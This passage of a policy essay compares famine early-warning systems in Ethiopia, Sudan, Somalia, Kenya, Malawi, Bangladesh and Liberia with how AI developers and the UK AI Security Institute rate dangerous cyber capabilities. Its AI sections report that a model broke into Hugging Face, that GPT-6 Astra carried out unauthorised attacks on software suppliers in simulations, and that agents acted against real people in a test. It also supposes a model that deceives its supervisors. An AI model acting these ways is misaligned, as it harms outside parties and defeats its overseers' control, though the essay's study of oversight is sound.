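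Control of territory probably explains much of the difference from Ethiopia. Sudan's government was fighting a paramilitary force that held most of Darfur, so it could not close the whole region to data collectors. Aid agencies and local groups continued to measure malnutrition in some places. The withdrawal still mattered, because survey teams need government visas and travel permits, but it did not give the government a veto. In both countries, the classifier's formal right to publish was useful only to the extent that it could still obtain information.

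### When the funder objects

The government that funds a warning system can also put pressure on it. On 23 December 2024, the day Sudan suspended its participation in the IPC, FEWS NET warned that famine was developing in the North Gaza governorate. Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, publicly called the alert inaccurate and irresponsible. USAID, which funded FEWS NET, asked it to withdraw the alert, and FEWS NET did so within days.

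Lew's criticism had some substance. FEWS NET had assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people remained in the governorate, while Lew put the number at 7,000 to 15,000. At the famine threshold, 14 people would die each day in a population of 70,000, and two in a population of 10,000. If the true number was at the bottom of Lew's range, the area also had too few people to meet the IPC's minimum for a separate classification.

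An outsider could not easily tell whether USAID was correcting a mistake or suppressing an unwelcome warning. Earlier that year, the Famine Review Committee had also disagreed with FEWS NET about northern Gaza, but it published its reasons and FEWS NET's analysis remained available, so readers could compare the two. A funder that has an alert removed prevents that comparison, even if it is right about the numbers.

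A month later the freeze on US foreign aid took FEWS NET offline until the end of June 2025. The freeze covered most American aid, so there is no good reason to think it was punishment for the Gaza alert. FEWS NET's projections for places unconnected to that dispute also stopped. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) notes that FEWS NET missed two of the year's three regular assessment cycles.

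Other sources of data were shrinking too. The World Food Program interviewed 1.1 million households in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. The UN's refugee and migration agencies had each cut their data staff by about 40% by early 2026. In the March 2026 round of hunger analysis in West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries had newly collected data to support it.

The 2026 global report on food crises covered fewer countries than any edition in the previous ten years. It had no usable data on acute hunger for 18 of the 65 places it set out to analyse. The World Bank's researchers estimate that those 18 places had about 44 million (13%) of the 335 million people in Phase 3 or worse. They also write that nearly one in three people in crisis-affected areas were outside official monitoring, but that figure is closer to the share of places without data than to the share of people living in them.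 Even at 13%, millions of people can move into a worse phase without anyone being able to classify it. The 2026 report attributes the gaps to limited money, restrictions on collecting or sharing data, and the low priority given to the work, so a government that wants to avoid a finding may be able to do so just by letting the surveys lapse.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

An AI developer usually tests its own model, decides which level the model has reached and announces the result. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, a committee of the board oversees the decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

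A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

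Most of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

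OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names one outside tester for this capability, the security company Irregular. Irregular's results were strong but less conclusive. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the top grade, Elite.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development after a Critical rating until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It had also stopped some training for two weeks, but it says it did so because another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smaller-scale work then continued, and OpenAI restarted a large training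 run on 28 August.

To release Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more harmful requests, added monitors that can stop it in the middle of a task, and gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. These substantial measures delayed the model. But the halt ends once OpenAI specifies a standard, so the company that has to stop also decides when it may start again. The *Path to Astra* announcement lists the safeguards but gives no general standard that an outsider could use to check them.

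OpenAI can also change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, although the September rating used the same definition of Critical as before. OpenAI (2026) had written in May that some of the framework's practices go beyond current legal requirements.

OpenAI was nevertheless much quicker to announce bad news than the governments of Ethiopia and Sudan. One likely reason is that the rating delayed the model by weeks but didn't stop OpenAI from selling it. A top rating also signals to customers that the model is exceptionally capable, so a developer can gain from raising an alarm, much as an aid agency can. A rating that kept a model off the market for a year would be a better test of the company's candour.

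### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a British government department, published its own evidence on 1 December. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that, unlike its first simulated company network, this one had no deliberately planted way in.

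The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

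This is good evidence for the kind of Critical capability in which a model needs only a goal. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. It is weaker evidence that they can break into many critical systems, because AISI tested them on only one network.

The network was also less secure than AISI intended. Zorz (2026) lists the main limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*: no people were defending the network, its software lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. These faults make it more doubtful that the network was "hardened", but GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, which suggests that the task was still not easy. AISI had also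 switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured their capability rather than what an ordinary user could do with them.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. For GPT-6 Astra, however, the published finding came almost three months after the model's public release. It could confirm OpenAI's rating, but it came too late to help anyone outside the company judge whether the release was safe.

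### What an independent classifier needs

The famine cases suggest that an independent classifier needs four things. Ethiopia's expulsion of the IPC shows that it needs access to data that the subject cannot cut off. FEWS NET's shutdown shows that it needs secure funding, and FEWS NET's withdrawn alert shows that it must be required to publish. It also needs the authority to classify without the government's consent, because the committee could not have reached a finding in Pibor or Sudan without it.

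| Condition | Famine Review Committee | FEWS NET | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own access to data | No, it uses other people's surveys | Partly, through satellites and market prices | No for internal data, which developers must share | Partly: it can test open models freely, but needs agreement for unreleased ones |
| Funding the subject cannot cut | Partly: members are volunteers, but donors pay for the IPC | Yes for most countries, but not for the United States | Yes, it takes no payment from developers for reviews | Yes for developers, but not for the British government |
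| Duty to publish | Publishes its findings and reasons | Publishes regularly, but withdrew an alert at its funder's request | No, and its terms vary from one review to the next | Publishes often, by choice |
| Authority to classify without consent | Yes | Yes | Can give an opinion that binds nobody | Can give an opinion that binds nobody |

The cases also show that two of these conditions need rewording. The committee had no survey teams of its own in Sudan but still found famine, because several organisations were collecting data and the government could not stop them all. Data from several independent sources may therefore work as well as a classifier's own. In the Gaza case, the funder, the United States, was not the subject of the alert, but it was a close ally of Israel and was helping to negotiate over aid. A funder needs to have no strong interest in the result, which is a harder condition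 to meet than being independent of the subject.

METR is strongest on funding and weakest on access and publication. Its terms improved between its May review of Anthropic and its October assessment, but both times they depended on what Anthropic would agree to.

AISI's access also depends mostly on developers' agreement. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". Earlier that year the British government had signed broader memoranda with both companies and with Cohere, another developer. AISI says these include commitments to work with the institute. Such commitments are more dependable than informal favours but weaker than a legal right to test. AISI has more freedom with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and developers cannot withdraw that access after releasing the weights. It has tested Chinese open-weight models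 such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department and joined AISI in testing the Chinese model Kimi K3. A developer can't cut either institute's budget, but a government can, as happened to FEWS NET. A government may also want AI companies to invest in the country, or may see them as a national asset.

AISI's record on publishing is encouraging because it has released a finding that could embarrass a partner. On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows its developer's intentions and limits. On 28 September AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two organisations ran different tests, so both statements may be accurate. AISI also disclosed an incident in which AI agents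 acted against real people and organisations during one of its own tests.

Giving a classifier too much power over developers could discourage them from sharing evidence. AISI could test the Astra models with their safeguards off only because OpenAI cooperated, and a company that expects an outside body to overrule it may share as little as the law allows. That risk is a reason to give classifiers a legal right to the evidence. Independence doesn't prevent mistakes either, as the population figures for North Gaza suggest, but a second classifier with different data helps with those.

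The December finding agreed with OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much authority AISI has. The harder case would be a developer rating its model High when AISI's tests indicate Critical. The Famine Review Committee had a similar disagreement with the working group over Pibor, and the committee's classification replaced the group's for the west of the county. AISI could publish its result, but under OpenAI's framework the company's leadership would still decide the rating.

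## Why response comes late after a clear warning

Even a classifier with good data, secure funding and a duty to publish can issue a warning that nobody acts on. Somalia is a useful case for studying why, because analysts there gave clear warnings in four crises, in 2011, 2017, 2022 and 2026, and donors and relief agencies responded differently each time.

### The 2011 famine

Two rainy seasons in a row failed before the 2011 famine in Somalia. In the 11 months before the UN declared famine in two southern regions on 20 July, FEWS NET and the FAO's food security unit for Somalia issued increasingly urgent warnings. In FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), Hillbruner and Moloney point to a specific famine warning in March 2011 and judge the warnings overall to be unusually early, frequent and good. Both had worked for the organisations that issued the warnings, but the outside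 researchers Seal and Bailey agree with them, calling the warnings "sufficient, timely, and robust" in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (2013).

Donors did not respond to the warnings. The UN had appealed for $535 million in late 2010, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. declares famine in southern Somalia* (2011) reports that the appeal was still more than $250 million short when the UN declared the famine. *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey, 2013), a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, shows that both the appeal and the donations stayed almost flat until July 2011, despite the warnings. The relief agencies had not asked for more because, according to Seal and Bailey, they thought it politically unrealistic, given what donors wanted in Somalia. Once the UN had declared a famine, the agencies responded rapidly.

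In *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, Checchi and Robinson (2013) estimated that about 258,000 more people died from October 2010 to April 2012 than would have died if food had stayed as affordable as before and hunger had not brought epidemics. Just over half of them were children under five. They estimated the death rate for each area and month from 205 household surveys and data on food prices, fighting, epidemics and aid. Including two other ways of estimating expected deaths, which they trusted less, the range is 143,000 to 273,000.

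Deaths rose above the expected level in October 2010, nine months before the declaration. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2023*, from FSIN, a network that pools data on hunger, estimates that 43% of the deaths occurred before the Phase 5 criteria were met. That is about 111,000 people. World Food Program USA's *Scenes From a Looming Famine in Somalia* gives a consistent figure of more than 100,000 deaths before the declaration. If the true total was only 143,000, the same share would be about 61,000. These estimates of early deaths depend heavily on the statistical model, because surveys covered little of the period before May 2011. Even the lowest estimate means tens of thousands of people died while the appeal was about half funded.

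### War, law and access in 2011

More money would not have solved everything, because al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controlled most of the area where the famine took hold. The World Food Program had left in January 2010 after repeated attacks on its staff, and al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. Shortly after the agency left, a UN report alleged that large amounts of its food had been diverted, some of it to al-Shabaab.

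The World Food Program was still officially the "provider of last resort" for food aid in a region where it could not work, and nobody had made a contingency plan for its absence. It also led the committee that coordinated that aid. Bailey found that the committee apparently held no meetings in the last five months of 2010, as the first warnings came in, and then only two, in early 2011, until the eve of the famine declaration.

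American law was a separate obstacle, because aid workers feared prosecution under US sanctions and the PATRIOT Act for helping people in areas that al-Shabaab governed. The United States also withdrew much of its own support and imposed strict reporting rules on the rest. Donors halved their funding for southern and central Somalia between 2008 and 2011, even as the danger grew.

Some analysts think the famine may have been unavoidable even if the money had come early, because so few agencies could reach the people at risk. Bailey accepts that nobody could have prevented all of the harm but argues that agencies could have done far more. His view seems better supported, because Doctors Without Borders, the Red Cross and several Islamic charities kept working in al-Shabaab's territory throughout, with some restrictions, and could presumably have used more money.

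Checchi and Robinson's model also suggests that aid made a large difference. Where a day's wage bought very little grain, death rates were much higher if the World Food Program was absent, and the two problems together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. An agency may leave because a place is already dangerous, but the model accounts for armed conflict separately.

### Earlier money in 2017 and 2022

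Rains failed in late 2016 and again in 2017. FSIN reports that donors provided $1.1 billion in emergency funding when analysts identified a risk of famine, rather than waiting for one to begin. Analysts did not later classify a famine.

Estimated deaths were much lower than for 2011, though still high. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023) estimates 44,700 deaths for 2017–2018, or 163,800 on pessimistic assumptions. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which had more than five times as many usable surveys, estimates 79,600 excess deaths from January 2017 to June 2019, with a 95% range of 8,200 to 129,600.

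The early money may not explain the whole difference from 2011, because the two droughts were not alike. In 2017 the excess deaths were spread across the country rather than concentrated in the south, and heavy rain ended the drought in mid-2018. Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the $1.1 billion, so the evidence that it averted a famine is indirect, and the claim is plausible but not proven. Aid arrived before deaths reached famine levels, and in the earlier crisis death rates had been highest where food was unaffordable and aid was missing.

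In 2022, after several more failed seasons, analysts went further and projected famine in some areas and among some groups. Health Policy Watch explained at the time that a projection means there is still a "narrow window" to prevent famine. The projection raised $980 million, and the IPC never classified a famine. UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred* describes the famine as "narrowly averted".

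Many people in Somalia still died. UNICEF's *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022* (2023) reports an estimate by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London of 43,000 excess deaths that year, half of them among children under five. Ouchtar and colleagues have since lowered the estimate for 2022 to 36,200, with a range from 1,700 to 61,600, and put the toll for January 2022 to June 2024 at 71,100. A donor who looked only at whether famine had been declared would have concluded that the worst had not happened. Ebrima Saidy of Save the Children told ABC News at a nutrition centre in Somalia that "the declaration of famine is irrelevant".

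The obstacle in 2022 was different from the one in 2011. Aid groups told ABC News that they had built up their capacity in Somalia since the famine but were short of money, because donors were spending on the war in Ukraine and the pandemic. The FAO's projects in the country were only 24% funded.

According to FSIN's funding figures, donors gave only about half as much in 2016 and in each year from 2018 to 2021 as in 2017 or 2022, although 400,000 to 600,000 Somalis were in Phase 4 each year. Donors had moved from acting on a declared famine to acting on a forecast one. That gained months, but they were still waiting for a forecast of famine, while the IPC calls for urgent action from Phase 3.

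The two droughts had similar death tolls, even though data, coordination and the speed of response had improved in between. Ouchtar and her co-authors argue that technical gains alone have therefore not been enough to reduce the risk of death. This may be too pessimistic. Their ranges are wide enough to allow for a real improvement, Somalia had nearly 3 million more people by the second drought, and that drought brought five poor harvests in a row. Holding the death rate steady in a worse drought could be a success.

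### A plan and a shrinking budget in 2026

The warning in early 2026 was as clear as any earlier one. FEWS NET's *High needs expected through September despite anticipated average gu rains* (2026) reports that the late 2025 rains failed and that the cereal harvest was 83% below average, the lowest on record for that season. Drought displaced about 166,000 people in January alone. FEWS NET expected 6 to 7 million people to need food aid between February and April.

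This time Somalia's government had a plan ready. On 5 February it activated its National Preparedness Plan for food crises, which had never been used before. The national statistics bureau monitored the risk, the planning ministry consulted technical experts, and the prime minister gave final approval. Three weeks later, officials, UN agencies, donors and charities met to support the plan. In the World Bank's *Joint Communiqué* (2026), they credited the government with mobilising money and starting emergency programmes, and promised financial help of their own without naming sums.

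A country can activate a plan on time and still lack the means to carry it out. Aid was shrinking at the time. FEWS NET counted about 734,000 people who received food or cash in January, 26% fewer than a year earlier, and the United States froze nearly all its aid that month. About two weeks after the government activated the plan, the World Food Program warned that its food aid could stop. The plan still had some effect, as the agency sent cash to more than 380,000 people through government systems as the drought worsened.

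In September the IPC found a risk of famine among displaced people in Baidoa if floods were worse than expected. Even without such floods, it projected that nearly 26,000 of the displaced would be in Phase 5 by the end of the year. The World Food Program says it needs $162 million to continue life-saving aid until March 2027. More than 230 nutrition centres have closed, leaving 1.1 million children and mothers without their help.

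A famine-risk finding in 2017 brought in $1.1 billion, but the 2026 record shows no sign of a comparable surge in funding after that year's finding. Part of the difference may be reasonable, since the 2026 finding concerned one group of people in one town. But donors were also giving far less more widely. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) reports that aid to the five places in gravest danger (Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen) fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025.

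Funding was falling behind need well before these cuts. According to Bailey, donations to the World Food Program more than doubled between 2002 and 2012, yet the unmet part of UN appeals for the Horn of Africa and the Sahel grew from nearly $130 million to over $2.1 billion. Since 2022, aid itself has been falling.

### Which delays a better warning would cure

At least four things delayed the response in the four crises: waiting for certainty, a lack of reserved money, legal barriers, and a lack of capacity to deliver. These causes need different remedies, and only the first is mainly a problem of information.

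Some of the delay in 2011 came from honest doubt. Millions of people in the region were hungry even in ordinary years, so it was hard to tell a bad dry season from a catastrophic one. Many aid workers expected 2011 to be much like any other dry year. One told Bailey, "we knew a famine was coming, we just didn't know when". A more precise forecast would have helped these aid workers.

Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, argues, however, that much of the doubt was a convenient excuse. A donor who already prefers not to pay can always ask for another survey, which the researchers Buchanan-Smith and Davies call an "escape hatch". The pattern of funding supports this view. If uncertainty had mainly held donors back, they should have given more as the forecasts became firmer, especially after the famine warning in March. Funding stayed flat until July, and Bailey writes that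 the humanitarian system "remained dormant" while the warnings accumulated.

More lead time can make delay easier. Donors with ten months' warning of a famine can put off the decision or hope that another government will pay, whereas people with ten minutes' warning of a tornado have to decide at once whether to take shelter. Bailey adds that officials who allocate aid in one capital often don't know their counterparts in another, so each can easily assume that someone else is acting. Officials also risk more blame for spending on a crisis that never comes than for waiting.

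Better warnings do not create a reserve of money either. In 2022 and 2026 the aid agencies warned of what was coming, but donors had committed too little in advance. Hillbruner and Moloney conclude that preventable food emergencies will probably continue, however good the warnings are, unless decision-makers have incentives to act early.

Better forecasts do even less to overcome legal barriers. A charity that fears prosecution for working in al-Shabaab's territory will still fear it after a more accurate forecast. Only a change in the law or a credible promise not to prosecute would help.

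Limited capacity to deliver aid is only partly a forecasting problem. Agencies in the Horn of Africa typically needed three to five months to start a programme. If they had begun on the famine warning of March 2011, their aid would have arrived between June and August, which was already late for many people. A warning in December would have given them enough time. But research that Bailey cites found that agencies could cut those months to weeks or days by preparing beforehand, which doesn't require a better forecast. Al-Shabaab also refused to let the World Food Program return, and a better forecast would not have changed that.

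The best evidence against this pattern comes from the crises of 2017 and 2022, when warnings did bring in money. This was probably more because donors had become more willing to act since 2011 than because the warnings had improved. Bailey thinks donors responded fairly quickly to a food crisis in the Sahel in 2012 mainly out of shame over Somalia. But that shame had faded by 2026, and it was no substitute for money set aside in advance.

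### The same causes in AI

Each of these causes has a counterpart in AI, where the warning is usually a test result.

| Cause of delay | AI counterpart | Would a better test cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for certainty | Tests neither show nor rule out a dangerous capability | Often, if the developer has said in advance what result is enough |
| No money reserved | The developer has set aside no engineers or computing power for safeguards | No, though an earlier result leaves more time to find them |
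| Legal barriers | Rival developers fear breaking competition law if they agree to slow down | No |
| No capacity to deliver | The safeguard is not ready, or nobody knows how to build one | Only if the test also shows what needs fixing |

The last row contains the biggest difference from famine. Relief workers know that a starving district needs food or cash, clean water, vaccines and treatment for malnourished children. Delivering these can be extremely hard, but they already exist. Some AI safeguards also exist already. Developers know how to filter requests for weapons advice and how to guard a model's weights more closely, though neither measure is perfect.

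For other risks, researchers are still looking for a remedy. Suppose a model does most of a company's research, and tests show that it sometimes deceives the people who supervise it. More training might remove the deception or only teach the model to hide it better. Current methods can't reliably distinguish the two outcomes, so the company would have a clear warning without a reliable way to fix the problem.

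This also makes it hard to work out how early to set a trigger, because that depends on how long the response will take. An agency can estimate how long a grain shipment takes, and a developer can estimate how long it takes to install a known security system, but nobody can reliably predict when a scientific discovery will be made. If the search might take one year or ten, no trigger level guarantees that the remedy will be ready.

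A trigger can still start a response of known length, such as restricting the model or stopping its training, while researchers look for a remedy. Such a pause only provides time, so its value depends on whether anyone uses that time well and on how soon another developer builds the same kind of model.

Better tests may be more useful in AI than better forecasts are in famine, because tests can help researchers find the remedy. If a test shows how a model deceives its supervisors, researchers can work on that behavior, whereas a more precise rainfall forecast doesn't improve anyone's knowledge of how to grow grain.

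### Project Glasswing and the open-weight lag

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software before attackers had anything similar.

This response began in time largely because the usual causes of delay were absent. Anthropic owned the model and could hold it back without a donor's money or a hostile authority's permission. It acted on its own judgement, without waiting for a real attack. The remedy was also familiar, since programmers have long repaired software flaws, and the model that created the danger could help them.

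It is less certain how much the defenders gained. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This matters because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, although being able to exploit flaws still helps them decide which ones to repair first.

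The restriction could protect people only until others had similar abilities without Anthropic's controls. On 9 June, Anthropic began offering the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Open-weight models are a better measure of when that protection ends, because their developers can't monitor a downloaded copy or take it back.

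By that measure, the window lasted about seven months, ending when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor, and would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed material on cyberattacks from its training. These scores don't establish that Kimi K3.1 Pro can do everything Claude Mythos Preview could, so the real window may have been longer. It may have been shorter for any attacker who could get around the safeguards on a commercial model.

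To gain seven months from a trigger, a developer would normally have to act while the indicator was still well below the dangerous level. Anthropic gained a similar amount of time by keeping its model out of general use after it had become dangerous. Relief agencies have no equivalent option, because they cannot delay a drought while food is on its way.

A software repair protects people only once it is installed, just as food aid helps only once it is delivered. Seven months may be enough for a large software company to find and repair many of the flaws in its products, but it is less likely to be enough for a small hospital that runs old software and has nobody to install the repairs.

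## Triggers that tie a warning to money and action in advance

Each IPC phase has a response objective, but nobody is obliged to pursue it. When analysts move a district from Phase 3 to Phase 4, no donor has to send money and no official has to call a meeting. For well over a century, governments and aid agencies have tried to tie warnings to action through triggers, which differ in the condition they use, who makes the final decision, what they release and how fast.

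### The Famine Codes of British India

After a famine in 1876–78 killed more than five million people in India, a British commission recommended standing instructions for future famines. Provincial governments adopted these instructions, known as the Famine Codes, from the 1880s.

The codes gave officials duties even in good years. Each district had to keep plans for public works, such as roads and ponds, that it could start at short notice. Local officials had to report signs of distress, including rising grain prices, lenders refusing credit and people wandering in search of food. If the signs were worrying, the district opened *test works*, which offered hard labour for a wage that bought little more than a day's food. A farmer with grain in store would stay away, so a crowd at the site was good evidence of need. The provincial government could then declare a famine, which obliged officials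 to open relief works for everyone able to work and to feed those who were not.

Test works measured hunger by what people were willing to do, and also provided some help. But they detected hunger late, because people came only when they were desperate.

The bigger weakness was that declaring a famine triggered the expensive duties, so a government could avoid the expense by not declaring one. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed between two and three million people, and the provincial government never declared it under the code. The governor explained to the viceroy that Bengal lacked the food for the rations the code prescribed.

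In 1963 the Indian state of Maharashtra passed a law deleting the word "famine" from its statutes, on the grounds that famine could no longer develop there. When a severe drought came in 1970–73, the state opened relief works under the label of "scarcity", and they employed nearly five million people at their peak. Deleting the word did little harm there because officials were willing to use the milder term, which still led to relief.

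### Kenya's emergency cash payments

Kenya's drought authority classifies each of the country's dry counties every month as normal, alert, alarm, emergency or recovery. Officials have to use some judgement because they base the classification on several indicators, such as rainfall, pasture, milk production, food prices and child malnutrition. The Hunger Safety Net Programme, which gives cash to poor households in the arid north, bases its emergency payments on a single number.

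That number is the Vegetation Condition Index. Satellites measure how green an area is, and analysts compare the reading with the lowest and highest on record for the same time of year:

index = 100 × (current − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If greenness in an area has ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 and is now 0.20, the index is about 17. The programme uses a three-month average so that one cloudy or rainy week does not decide the result.

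In the design Kenya introduced in the mid-2010s, the poorest households received regular payments whatever the weather. If the index fell below 20, the programme made an extra payment to enough other households to reach about half of those in the area. Below 10, it aimed to reach about three-quarters. The extra payments did not require an emergency declaration, and staff had already registered most households in four counties and opened bank accounts for them, so the money could arrive within weeks.

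In exchange for this speed, the programme responds only to what the satellite can measure. A satellite may record a healthy pasture where an inedible shrub has spread. It also can't detect a cattle raid or a rise in the price of maize. A herder whose goats died in the drought may get no further emergency payment once rain has turned the ground green, even though the herd will take years to recover.

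### African Risk Capacity and Malawi's failed harvest

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, sells governments insurance against drought. A government chooses in advance how severe a drought must be before the policy pays, and writes a plan for spending the money. During the season, the agency's software uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how well crops are growing, how many people a poor harvest will affect, and what it will cost to help them. If the estimated cost passes the agreed level, the insurer pays, normally within a few weeks of the end of the season.

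Insurance of this kind has *basis risk*, the risk that the trigger's measure doesn't match the real harm, so that the policy pays out when it shouldn't or doesn't when it should. This happened to Malawi in 2015–16, its first season with a policy, for which the government paid a premium of nearly $5 million. El Niño brought drought, the maize harvest failed, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of disaster. The authorities counted about 6.5 million people in need of food, but the software estimated that the drought had affected only about 20,000, so the policy did not pay out.

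Investigators traced most of the error to the software's assumption that farmers grew a slow-maturing type of maize. Many had switched to faster-maturing types, so the software matched the rainfall to the wrong weeks of the crop's growth. After correcting the assumption, the agency agreed in November 2016, more than six months after the declaration, to pay about $8 million, or roughly $1.25 for each person in need.

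The measure was wrong and the policy had no quick way to correct it, so the agency set the model's result aside only after months of argument. The insurance was meant to prevent that kind of delay, which happened even though Malawi's government had not hesitated and the insurer had the money.

### Flood cash in Bangladesh

The UN's version of this idea is called anticipatory action, in which agencies release aid on a forecast, before the worst harm occurs. It has three parts, which agencies settle before the season starts: a forecast-based trigger, a plan of action, and money that someone has already promised. A pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020 is the best documented case, thanks to Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*

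The pilot had two triggers. The first, for readiness, required a ten-day forecast with a better than even chance of a one-in-five-year flood for three days in a row. It fired on 4 July, and the World Food Program began telephoning households to check their details. The second required a five-day forecast that the river would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. It fired on 11 July and committed the agency to pay. The first payments went out three days later, just before the river peaked at the main gauge.

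Each household received about $53, or roughly two weeks' spending on food. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* describes this as the fastest transfer in the history of the UN's emergency fund. In 2019, similar aid arrived 100 days after the flood peak.

The forecast was accurate and the money was ready, but many of the intended households got nothing. The World Food Program listed 40,000 households, reached 38,000 by phone and paid 23,434, or 59% of the list. The rest went unpaid largely because the agency had time to contract only one mobile-payment company, and many people had no working account with it.

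In *How to bolster food security through global early-warning systems*, Bharadwaj, King and Budimir (2025) distinguish between "build" funding, which sets up the forecasts and plans, and "fuel" funding, which pays for the response once a trigger fires. The missing households in Bangladesh needed more build funding beforehand, to set up ways to pay them. More fuel funding would not have helped them.

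### Liberia's deadlines

Somalia's national preparedness plan, which its government activated in February 2026, is a newer type of plan that the World Bank promotes. Every country that uses the Bank's Early Response Financing, a fund for crises that are still developing, must write one. The World Bank's *Food Security Crisis Preparedness Plan* (2023) lists 26 countries that the Bank expected to write plans and suggests a timetable of about a year for doing so. Each plan must define a major food crisis, name the people who watch for one, and set steps and deadlines for bringing officials and donors together.

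The Government of Liberia's *Liberia Preparedness Plan for Food and Nutrition Security Crises*, in force since May 2024, is an example of such a plan.

| Step | Who takes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report on food security | A monitoring team led by the statistics institute and the agriculture ministry | Every three months, or as needed in a crisis |
| Judge whether the report points to a crisis | The same team | Three days after publication |
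| Vote on whether to escalate, by simple majority | Ministries, UN agencies and charities, led by the agriculture ministry | Three to four days after a briefing note |
| Propose measures and estimate their cost | The agriculture ministry | 15 business days in one passage, five in another |
| Decide whether to activate the plan | The vice president, advised by ministers and donors | Two to four business days after the request to meet |

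If the vice president decides against activation, the office must promptly publish a page or so of reasons. A vote not to escalate also leads to a public summary. This improves on most famine warning, where officials can ignore a warning without explaining themselves. Under the plan's stand-down rule, the special arrangements end when official reports show that the shock no longer poses a significant risk, and a review must follow within six months.

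Some of the details would cause trouble in a real crisis. The process is supposed to take two weeks, but the longer deadline for the proposals alone is three weeks. Some conditions are also easy to meet. A fire affecting 15 houses can count, as can a flood affecting 5,000 people in a country that floods every year. The government expects a qualifying crisis at most once every three years. If the conditions are met every rainy season, officials will probably learn to ignore them.

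The larger problem is that the vice president could meet every deadline and still have no money to spend. The Government of Liberia acknowledges in the plan that no funding is allocated for emergencies. It lists possible sources, including World Bank credit and its partners' budgets, but a decision to activate mainly leads to a statement asking those partners to do more "where possible".

### Three kinds of trigger

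These devices are of three kinds, which differ in how much they leave to the people in charge when the warning comes.

| Kind | What happens when the condition is met | What it guards against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Resources go out without a new decision | Hesitation, haggling and requests for another survey | The measure misses the harm, the reserve runs out, or the aid can't be delivered |
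| Deadline | Named people must decide by a set date | Drift, and officials who would rather not choose | They refuse, deny that the condition has been met, or agree without having any money |
| Advisory | People receive a warning or begin an assessment | Surprise | Nobody has to do anything more |

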